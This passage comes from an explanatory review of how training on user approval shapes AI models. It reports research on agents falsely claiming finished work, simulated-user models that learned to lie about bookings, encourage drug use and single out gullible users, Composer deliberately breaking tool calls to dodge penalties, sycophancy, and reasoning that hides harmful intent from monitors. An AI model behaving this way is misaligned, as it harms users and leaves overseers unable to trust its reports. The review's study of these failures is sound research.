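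Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they used the newer model with the passages cut as before, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They report that the original researchers said they had limited the information deliberately, because human judges have limited information too. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper never mentions this.

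The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect, at least in the reading task. It doesn't overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, because the critics didn't repeat the human part of the study. The experiment is best read as an extreme case of the problem that Lang and colleagues describe, in which the reward couldn't depend on the facts. The experiment also used models with about 7 billion weights each, which are far weaker than current ones.

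### Claims of work that nobody did

In the installation example, the assistant can hide an error but can't write the log itself. Lang and colleagues deliberately leave out assistants that tell the user what happened. Most current ones do, and the next section describes a simulated booking assistant that learned to lie about a failed booking. (An assistant may also have reason to restrict what a person observes in an assistance game, as a later section explains.)

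*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found agents inventing content to keep going on office tasks. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted 679 cases in which users described an agent misstating its actions, such as saying it had updated a file when it hadn't. Neither result shows how often ordinary work reports are false, since people are more likely to write about an agent that failed them.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a sample of 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents with the records of what the agents had done. In 37 percent of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it established. Some of those claims may have been true, so the figure doesn't measure how many reports contained falsehoods or lies.

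The researchers also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user objected. In 69 percent of them, the agent had overstated its success, often after doing some real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Another said it had fixed a database's missing tables, but when the user restarted the server, the same errors appeared because the new code discarded every instruction to create a table. If the user had given a thumbs-up before restarting, it would have rewarded a failed fix.

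When users did object, they typically needed three more messages to sort out the problem. About 40 percent of user messages in these exchanges expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. The comparison can't include users who never discovered the problem.

Full access to the record helps only if someone reads it well. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, the reports and the records and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It flagged 60 percent of them, and 87 percent when given more detailed guidance on what to check.

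Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, ran a controlled test that resembles the student's request to check her references. They asked twelve models to review collections of documents or code that were small enough for each model to take in at once. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else. Even so, agents left at least one file unopened in 68 percent of 1,140 runs. Their reports on those incomplete reviews fell into three groups:

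| What the report conveyed | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| The agent had read everything | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the gap | 27.5% |
| The review was incomplete | 19.6% |

The first two groups, which the researchers call misleading, made up 59 percent of incomplete reviews for Claude Opus 5 and 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, with the other models in between. The share was no lower for more capable models in the same family. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but they had warned their users that the review was incomplete.

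These rates come from tasks built to be demanding, because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so they can't be assumed to hold for everything agents do. A language model sorted the reports into the three groups, but it worked from an exact count of the files each agent had opened.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded work for looking finished. If a grader sees only the final report, one that mentions two unread files may score lower than one that claims to cover everything. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so training never distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it. The researchers tested neither explanation.

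They do cite OpenAI's explanation that o3, an earlier model, made false claims about its actions because graders rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In the file reviews, three later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. The problem clearly remained, but without a comparison model that lacked the new training, we can't tell whether the training helped.

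## What do models learn when they are trained to win users' approval?

Agents often overstate their work, but this doesn't show that training on users' approval causes it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested for this effect directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to lie about failed bookings, encourage addictions and endorse extreme political views, because the users rated such replies highly.

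The researchers call this *feedback gaming*, which means getting good feedback in ways that don't serve the user, including sycophancy, deception and manipulation. They avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the user, such as to her values, whereas their models mostly exploited flaws in how users rate.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model replied to simulated users in situations it hadn't seen before. A second language model, taking the user's point of view, gave a probability for each rating from 1 to 10. The reward was the average rating, weighted by these probabilities, so a reply with a 60 percent chance of an 8 and a 40 percent chance of a 3 got a reward of 6. The researchers then treated the best sixteenth of the conversations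 as if users had given them a thumbs-up, and the worst sixteenth as if users had given them a thumbs-down. KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, used these labels to adjust the model for the next round. This continued until the ratings stopped rising.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations for four settings. In the first set of runs, every user was *gameable*, meaning harmful replies could get good ratings from them.

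| Setting | What raised the rating | What the model learned | Average rating before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | support for a harmful habit that the user wants to continue | encouraging violence, theft or drug use | 4.3 → 8.6 |
| Booking | no mention of an error in the booking system | claiming success, or steering the user away from booking | 2.9 → 8.3 |
| Advice on actions | the user's good mood after doing something harmful | leaving out the dangers so that she goes ahead | 8.4 → 9.5 |
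| Politics | agreement with the user's ideology | endorsing even extreme views | 6.8 → 9.6 |

In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wonders whether to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model calls her plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so nobody notices. In the politics setting, users never state their ideology, but their choice of words reveals it, and the model learns to agree with the ideology it infers.

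The booking setting resembles the hidden installation error that Lang and colleagues describe. The booking tool always fails, the user can't see the failure, and she tends to give a bad rating if the model mentions it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip.

The advice setting is more complicated, because the user's actions affect her ratings. One user wonders whether to skip the drug that keeps her body from rejecting a transplanted organ. Another language model estimates how likely she is to skip it after reading the assistant's reply. If she does, the simulation tells her that it felt good, and she rates the next reply in that mood. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating by getting her to skip the drug. Training greatly increased the share of users who took the harmful action.

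Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the models hadn't been trained in. The model trained on advice scored 7.7 in the booking setting, against 2.9 for the original model, and consistently lied about bookings. The therapy model scored 9.6 in politics. But the booking model scored slightly lower than the original in therapy talk.

Harmful behaviour also increased in three Gemma 2 models from Google, the largest with 27 billion weights. Training models to imitate only the best conversations, instead of using KTO, gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably. The same team ran these checks in the same simulated settings, so the checks show only that the result doesn't depend on one model or one training method.

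### How a model singles out 2 percent of users

Many people who tell a chatbot about a gambling habit want help to stop. Williams and colleagues therefore reran the therapy setting with a mixture of gameable users, who still rewarded encouragement, and others who rewarded advice against the habit. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

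| Users in training | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Gameable users only | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| 2 percent gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

In a population with 2 percent gameable users, the last model would raise the overall average from 6.7 to 7.1. Gameable users contribute only 0.04 points to that rise because they are so few. A developer who watched the average would see an assistant improving for almost everyone, with no sign that it had become dangerous to a small group.

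To target these users, the model had to recognise them. In the main experiment, it received notes about each user, including character traits. The researchers compared how it replied to two versions of a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife, identical except for their traits. When the owner was open to feedback, the model helped him explore the causes of his anger. When he thought the chatbot infallible, it told him to shout more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

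The ratings in the table give a rough idea of how sure the model must be that a user is gameable before harmful behaviour has the higher expected rating. Let q be the probability it assigns to the user being gameable. Behaving like the model trained only on gameable users has an expected rating of 8.6q + 1.4(1 − q), and behaving like the original model has one of 4.3q + 6.8(1 − q). The first is higher when q is above about 0.56. If 2 percent of users are gameable, raising q that far takes a clue about 60 times as common among them as among other users. A note that someone considers the chatbot infallible could easily be such a clue.

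The researchers also tried less obvious clues, this time with half the users gameable. In one run, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the gameable users even faster than it had with notes about gullibility, so a trait doesn't need a sensible connection to the user's vulnerability. Other runs had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages differed subtly or not at all. When the model had a second turn, after seeing the user's reply, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

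Those runs show that mistakes about who is gameable can harm other users as well. They don't show that subtle clues would be enough to find a 2 percent minority, because when half the users are gameable, a clue only 1.3 times as common among them as among other users justifies the harmful behaviour by the same calculation.

Paid annotators are harder to target individually than users are. The model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals details about herself in the conversation, and an assistant that stores notes about her has even more information.

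### Safety data and a judge that filters the examples

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing public safety data into every round of training. These data pair safer and more harmful answers to the same request. They had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training examples, perhaps because a model can learn to answer ordinary safety questions well and still behave harmfully in the conversations where harm earns a better rating.

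The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried having it judge harm with a simple question, a long list of principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and using the five-point scale with negative examples didn't combine their benefits.

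In the booking setting, the judge could see the tool's error messages, and its instructions gave hiding them from the user as an example of deception. The model stopped lying about bookings but learned to change the user's mind instead. One user wants a pass for a film festival but worries that the subtitles will tire her. The ticket system then returns an error. The replies differ as follows:

| Model | Reply |
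|---|---|
| Original | mentions a technical problem and offers to try again |
| Trained on ratings | invents a weekend pass that costs $50 |
| Trained on ratings with the judge | agrees that subtitles can be tiring and suggests trying a short film first |

The user would eventually discover that the pass was invented, but she might never suspect the advice about subtitles. The judge missed much of this steering, so many such conversations stayed in the training data.

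The filter failed for another reason in therapy talk and politics. The judge removed much of the harmful material, but the models still produced it. The remaining conversations were borderline. If replies that went further in endorsing the user's wishes still got better ratings than cautious ones, each round would have pushed the model further in that direction. To prevent this, a filter would have to correct the ranking of the acceptable replies as well as remove the unacceptable ones.

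### How much depends on the simulated users?

The researchers wrote the preferences that their models learned to satisfy. In the therapy-talk setting, they told the simulated rater that a gameable user wants the chatbot to affirm a decision such as overspending. In the booking setting, they told the rater that the user doesn't like errors. Affirming decisions and hiding errors therefore predictably raised the ratings.

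The outcome still wasn't guaranteed, because the original model rarely behaved harmfully except in some of the advice conversations, and training could only reinforce replies that the model happened to produce. But it found the harmful strategies within a few rounds. The way it targeted a small minority of users and changed tactics under the filter is more informative than the flattery, because no one instructed the model to do either.

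Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a booking tool doesn't always fail and that harmful actions don't always feel good. They answer doubts about realism mainly with the 2 percent result, since a few real users who rate this way could be enough. People might do so because they enjoy validation, can't see what a tool did, or notice the harm only later. Some might reward harmful replies deliberately.

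Real ratings are also much rarer than simulated ones, but a large service could still collect enough. If 2 percent of users are gameable and they rate 1 to 3 percent of their conversations, the rate Chang and colleagues cite for all users, a million conversations would produce 200 to 600 ratings from gameable users. Whether that is enough depends on how consistently those users reward harm and how easily a model can recognise them, and the simulation can't establish either.

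The simulated conversations also end after one or two turns, so no user goes to the restaurant, finds there is no table and comes back to complain. In practice, such complaints could make lying less rewarding, but only if the developer connects them to the earlier reply. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and did not produce significantly more harm.

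They did not test real users, because repeatedly deploying such models would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained with RLHF. That offers some support, but less than they suggest, given the criticism by Chandna and colleagues.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

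On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours.

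The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI combines many reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its account, OpenAI doesn't identify the primary signal or give the weights of the signals.

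An invented example shows how a small change in weight could matter. Suppose the primary signal gives honest criticism of an essay 0.9 and flattery 0.7, while the thumbs signal gives the criticism 0.6 and the flattery 0.9. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the combined rewards are

criticism: 0.9 − 0.3w  
flattery: 0.7 + 0.2w

Training favours criticism when w is below 0.4 and flattery when it is above. Several small changes could each look harmless but together push w past 0.4.

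Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. But the company's standard tests looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. An A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different groups of users, also suggested that people liked the update. OpenAI trusted these results over the testers' doubts and later called that the wrong decision.

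The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this kind of fault. It used thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. If users like flattery, it will look like an improvement in such a test. The testers could at least ask whether the answers were good by some other standard.

A shorter, earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It also describes thumbs ratings as an established part of how the company shapes its models. OpenAI had therefore used such ratings before this update, evidently without causing a rollback of this kind.

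It's hard to say what caused the flattery, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and included fresher data, among other things. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and doesn't report a comparison between versions with and without the thumbs signal. It saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so generally. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but none can be ruled out as a cause on that basis, since the tests required for release didn't measure sycophancy.

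OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model earlier. According to the first account, the company would also give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. OpenAI made these commitments in 2025, and the accounts can't show how well they worked.

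### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

In 2023 the chatbot company Chai Research published work on rewarding its chatbots for user engagement. That year a widow said that her husband had died by suicide after talking with one of the company's chatbots. Williams and colleagues think that the published screenshots resemble their own models' replies and that engagement training could have contributed. The resemblance can't establish the cause, particularly without a comparison with chatbots that had no such training.

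Meta provides better evidence, because it compared models that differed only in how strongly training rewarded users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), these reactions were hearts that people could attach to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. The researchers call hearts implicit feedback, although people usually mean a heart as a judgement. Users attached one to about 0.1 percent of replies. People who gave more hearts on the first day were also more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. This is one reason the researchers chose hearts, though people who already liked the chatbot may have done both.

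They trained a reward model to predict hearts on a million replies, raising the share with hearts to 10 percent so that it had enough positive examples. It treated every reply without a heart as a negative example, even though most satisfied users never add one. Its average score still had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts across ten earlier chatbot versions. None of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so this could not show how well the score would predict hearts once a model learned to maximise it.

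The researchers next trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three were trained with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), but they differed in the additional weight given to hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
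|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28 percent increase in hearts means about 128 per 100,000 replies instead of 100. The smaller gain is uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 18.7 percent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user can write many. The 16 percent drop in the helpfulness score is hard to reconcile with the researchers' summary that the method raises hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. Safety scores also fell in both versions.

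The clearest case of gaming was models saying goodbye. Users often attach a heart when they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had typed gibberish. In another case, a model trained for hearts answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. Both trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline.

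The goodbyes explain only a small part of the 28 percent gain in hearts, however. If adding "bye" really doubled the chance of a heart, increasing its use from 0.72 to 2.8 percent of replies would raise the overall rate of hearts by about 2 percent. The replies also became more cheerful but not longer, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some of those users may have preferred a warmer chatbot, and giving them one wouldn't be gaming the reward. But Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes penalised proper refusals, so it offered little protection against replies that were pleasant but wrong.

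### Code that users keep or reject

Programmers' reactions to code may be more informative, because code that doesn't work gets in their way. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor trains a model that can suggest a programmer's next change as they type. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. The system handles more than 400 million requests a day.

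In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. Training estimates how a change in the weights θ would affect the average reward J with the formula

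∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here π(a | s, θ) is the probability of action a when the code is in state s, and R is the reward. The formula makes rewarded suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. It is valid only for suggestions made by the current model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their reactions before taking the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours.

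The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The gain came almost entirely from interrupting programmers less often with suggestions they didn't want. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no gaming.

A simple accept-or-reject reward can still favour the wrong suggestions. An obvious completion with a 90 percent chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.65, while a substantial one with a 50 percent chance gets 0.25, even if it would save far more work. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes the same concern about GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which could favour many short, simple suggestions.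 It then also began optimising for other measures, including how much of the accepted text programmers kept, and reports a 20 percent increase in accepted and retained characters.

Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company could release a new version based on users' responses as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company gives no margins of error for these small gains.

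The researchers also report two ways in which Composer gamed its reward. In one, Composer began to make broken tool calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail. The training system had discarded every example with an incorrect tool call, so Composer avoided a penalty for these failures. Counting broken calls as negative examples removed this advantage.

In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of its edits. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Asking is often useful when a request is ambiguous, as the discussion of belief states showed. But here, asking could benefit Composer even if it learned nothing from the answer, because the question postponed the risk. The researchers noticed that the proportion of edits was falling and changed the reward.

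Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed when models train on real users, because people who are trying to finish something are harder to satisfy than a simulated test. They treat each trick as a bug report that helps to improve the reward. This is plausible when the trick gets in the user's way, as repeated questions do. Real users would have helped much less with the GPT-4o update, since those in the A/B test appeared to like the flattery. Even in Composer's case, the company found the excessive questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, a measure outside the reward.

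### What sycophancy tests can miss

OpenAI plans to test for sycophancy before each release, which raises the question of how much such tests detect. Williams and colleagues ran two established sycophancy tests on their models. In the first, the user asks a quiz question and suggests that a certain answer is right or wrong. The score is the average change in the model's accuracy. In the second, the user asks for comments on an argument, a poem or a mathematical solution and adds, for example, that she wrote it or dislikes it. The score is the average change in how often the comments are the more positive ones. They also measured the probability of producing toxic text. Higher scores are worse on all three measures.

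| Model | Swayed on quiz questions | Swayed when giving comments | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, all gameable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
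| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

The booking model scored exactly the same as the original, although it had learned to lie about bookings. The model that manipulated people into harmful actions appeared less sycophantic than before. Adding safety data made the therapy model look much better on all three tests but left its behaviour in therapy conversations about as harmful as before. A developer who relied on these scores would have chosen the wrong model. The results come from small models from 2024, so they are better evidence about the tests than about how sycophantic current assistants are.

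Part of the explanation is that the tests measure other behavior. A model can resist a user's wrong answer in a quiz and still hide an error from her. The tests also lack the clues that trigger targeted harm. Separately, the researchers took a model trained with users of whom 10 percent were gameable and asked it whether to try methamphetamine. It strongly advised against the drug. When they added two lines describing the user as dependent on the chatbot and inclined to believe whatever it told him, it recommended the drug enthusiastically. A test would have to include such descriptions to reveal the problem, and a developer may not know in advance which ones matter.

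Reading the model's reasoning is an alternative, but the reasoning can also mislead. When the researchers instructed this model to write down its goals and motives before replying, it almost always presented harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes about the user, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him, yet the model advised against it in only one of 20 attempts. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find justifications for what they already want to do.

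The model's written reasoning is weak evidence that it intended to manipulate anyone, because the model had been repeatedly prompted for deeper motives and such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches an answer. But a monitor that checked only for stated bad intentions would have missed most of the harmful replies.

A language model that reads the conversations can recognise open encouragement of drug use or violence, though it often misses subtler steering. The conversations also have to resemble those used in training, because other prompts may not contain the clues that trigger the harmful behaviour. Outside evaluators usually don't have the training conversations, so this check depends on the developer.

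## Does a satisfied user mean a user who is better off?

Williams and colleagues could tell which replies harmed their simulated users because they had invented those users. Nobody knows that much about a real user. She may well be pleased with an answer because it helped her, but there are also several ways she can be pleased and still end up worse off.

Three hypothetical students all type "thanks, perfect" to an assistant. The assistant tells Anna the night before a deadline that her essay is ready, and she hands it in and fails. Beth asked for criticism, but the assistant has convinced her that her teacher's standards are silly, so she no longer wants criticism. Carla enjoys chatting with the assistant every evening but wishes she spent those evenings with friends.

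A developer could find Anna's problem by asking her again after she gets her grade (a later section covers feedback of this kind). Asking Beth again wouldn't help, because she would still be pleased. Carla might give every answer a thumbs-up and object only if someone asked her about the habit.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually describe only their own side of it, so an assistant can easily please them by agreeing. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants do this and how it affects the people they agree with. (This paper, published in *Science*, is separate from the work on models' assumptions about users described earlier.)

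The researchers gave 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, three sets of messages. One contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average. Another contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed these acts 47 percent of the time. The last contained 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the user's actions in 39 percent of these cases, and the models did so much more often.

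The paper sums this up as models affirming users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The figure appears to mean percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero by design. The rates also leave out answers that neither approved nor disapproved. The typical model took an explicit position on only 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so it explicitly approved of roughly a tenth of all the acts.

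The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute taken from Reddit and read a reply that supported or criticised their actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a supportive or critical model. The supportive model endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial products do. The table compares participants who got support with those who got criticism.

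| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Their own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, these differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Seventy-five percent of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received support.

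Participants nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher for quality, trusted the supportive model more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Many called it "objective" or "fair". When the researchers said that a reply came from an AI, participants trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. A thumbs-up in this setting would therefore have rewarded the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

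It is less certain whether those people were worse off. In the imagined conflicts, the Reddit community had judged who was in the wrong, and Cheng and colleagues found similar results with judgements from paid online workers. Nobody had judged the real conflicts. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they deliberately asked about ambiguous situations with fairly low stakes, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. They also measured intentions straight after the chat, so they can't say who later apologised or whether a friendship suffered.

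The experiments also had no neutral condition, so the gap between the groups could arise because support makes people more stubborn, because criticism makes them more contrite, or both. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as support. All the participants lived in the United States and spoke English, and people elsewhere may have different views on when to apologise.

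### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

Anthropic looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with its assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). The researchers call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning that a conversation could have such an effect. They used Claude models to classify the conversations.

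| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her own values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, in conversations about health | about 5% |
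| The same, in conversations about software development | under 1% |

In the severe cases, Claude told users they were right to believe that conspirators were watching them or that they were prophets. The potential for distorted beliefs came more often from Claude agreeing with what users already believed than from Claude inventing facts. Other users had Claude write messages to a partner or relative, sent them, and regretted it, and one summary of such cases includes the phrase "it wasn't me".

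To see how users rated such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 other conversations that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user had already adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or made judgments against their own values.

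This pattern would be expected if ratings reflect the harm that users notice. Someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, whereas someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks she has learned something. Most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them at the end of the conversation. But the low ratings for regretted actions are weaker evidence than they appear, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret.

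The comparison can't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. Users choose whether to rate, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Someone who shares a personal crisis may be more grateful for any answer. However, Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, so a difference between, say, programmers and people asking about relationships doesn't explain it.

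Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders lack. But the company's staff also chose the definitions, one of its models made the judgements, and nobody outside can repeat the analysis on the same conversations. In a check against human ratings, the model's ratings were within one level of the human ones more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The findings are unflattering to Anthropic, and the researchers published their instructions so that other companies could run the same test. Claude's rates may differ from those of other assistants.

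They also tested whether a reward model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited them, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. The rate of disempowering replies did not change much when the model chose from more answers. Its scores didn't favor such replies, as users' ratings did, but they did little to counteract that preference.

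A single conversation can't show what happens to a user afterwards. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared an AI that sought a relationship with the user to one that avoided it, over 20 daily sessions. According to Sharma and colleagues, neither of these randomised trials found a lasting benefit to well-being. That doesn't show that people were harmed.

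### When the assistant changes what the user wants

Beth's case would be difficult even if the assistant could read her mind. It would know that she used to want criticism and now doesn't, but it would still have to choose which preference to serve. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem by assuming that nothing about the user is hidden.

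They extend the usual model of an agent and its environment so that the user's reward can change. Let θ be her *cognitive state*, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. After each action a, the world and the user both change, with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and the reward for that step is R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on the θ that does the judging. A step can therefore be good by the standards of one θ and bad by those of another. Treating θ as one more part of the hidden state would help an assistant to predict the user, but not to decide whose verdict counts.

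In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them at first, and by his original standards each one is worth −100. Seeing one turns him into a believer, and by a believer's standards each is worth +100. Doing nothing is worth 0 and returns him to his original state. The table gives the total value of showing him a conspiracy theory at every step.

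| Number of steps | By Bob's initial preferences | By his preferences at each step | By his final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | −200 | 0 | +200 |
| 3 | −300 | +100 | +300 |

The best policy is always to do nothing under Bob's initial preferences, and always to show him conspiracy theories under his final ones, even if there is time for only one. If each step is scored by the preferences Bob has at that step, showing a single conspiracy theory isn't worthwhile and showing two breaks even. With three or more steps, the AI should convert him, because the later gains outweigh the initial loss of 100.

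These standards roughly match different ways of training. A system that learns from clicks or ratings as they arrive uses the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles the final standard because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. A developer who learns a user's reward once and then trains on long simulated conversations uses something like the initial standard.

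The initial standard looks safest for Bob only because he starts out sceptical. If he had been a believer when the developer learned his reward, the best policy under this standard would be to keep him one and convert him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. They give a similar example of a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would go on encouraging those patterns, although the user might have come to question them on his own.

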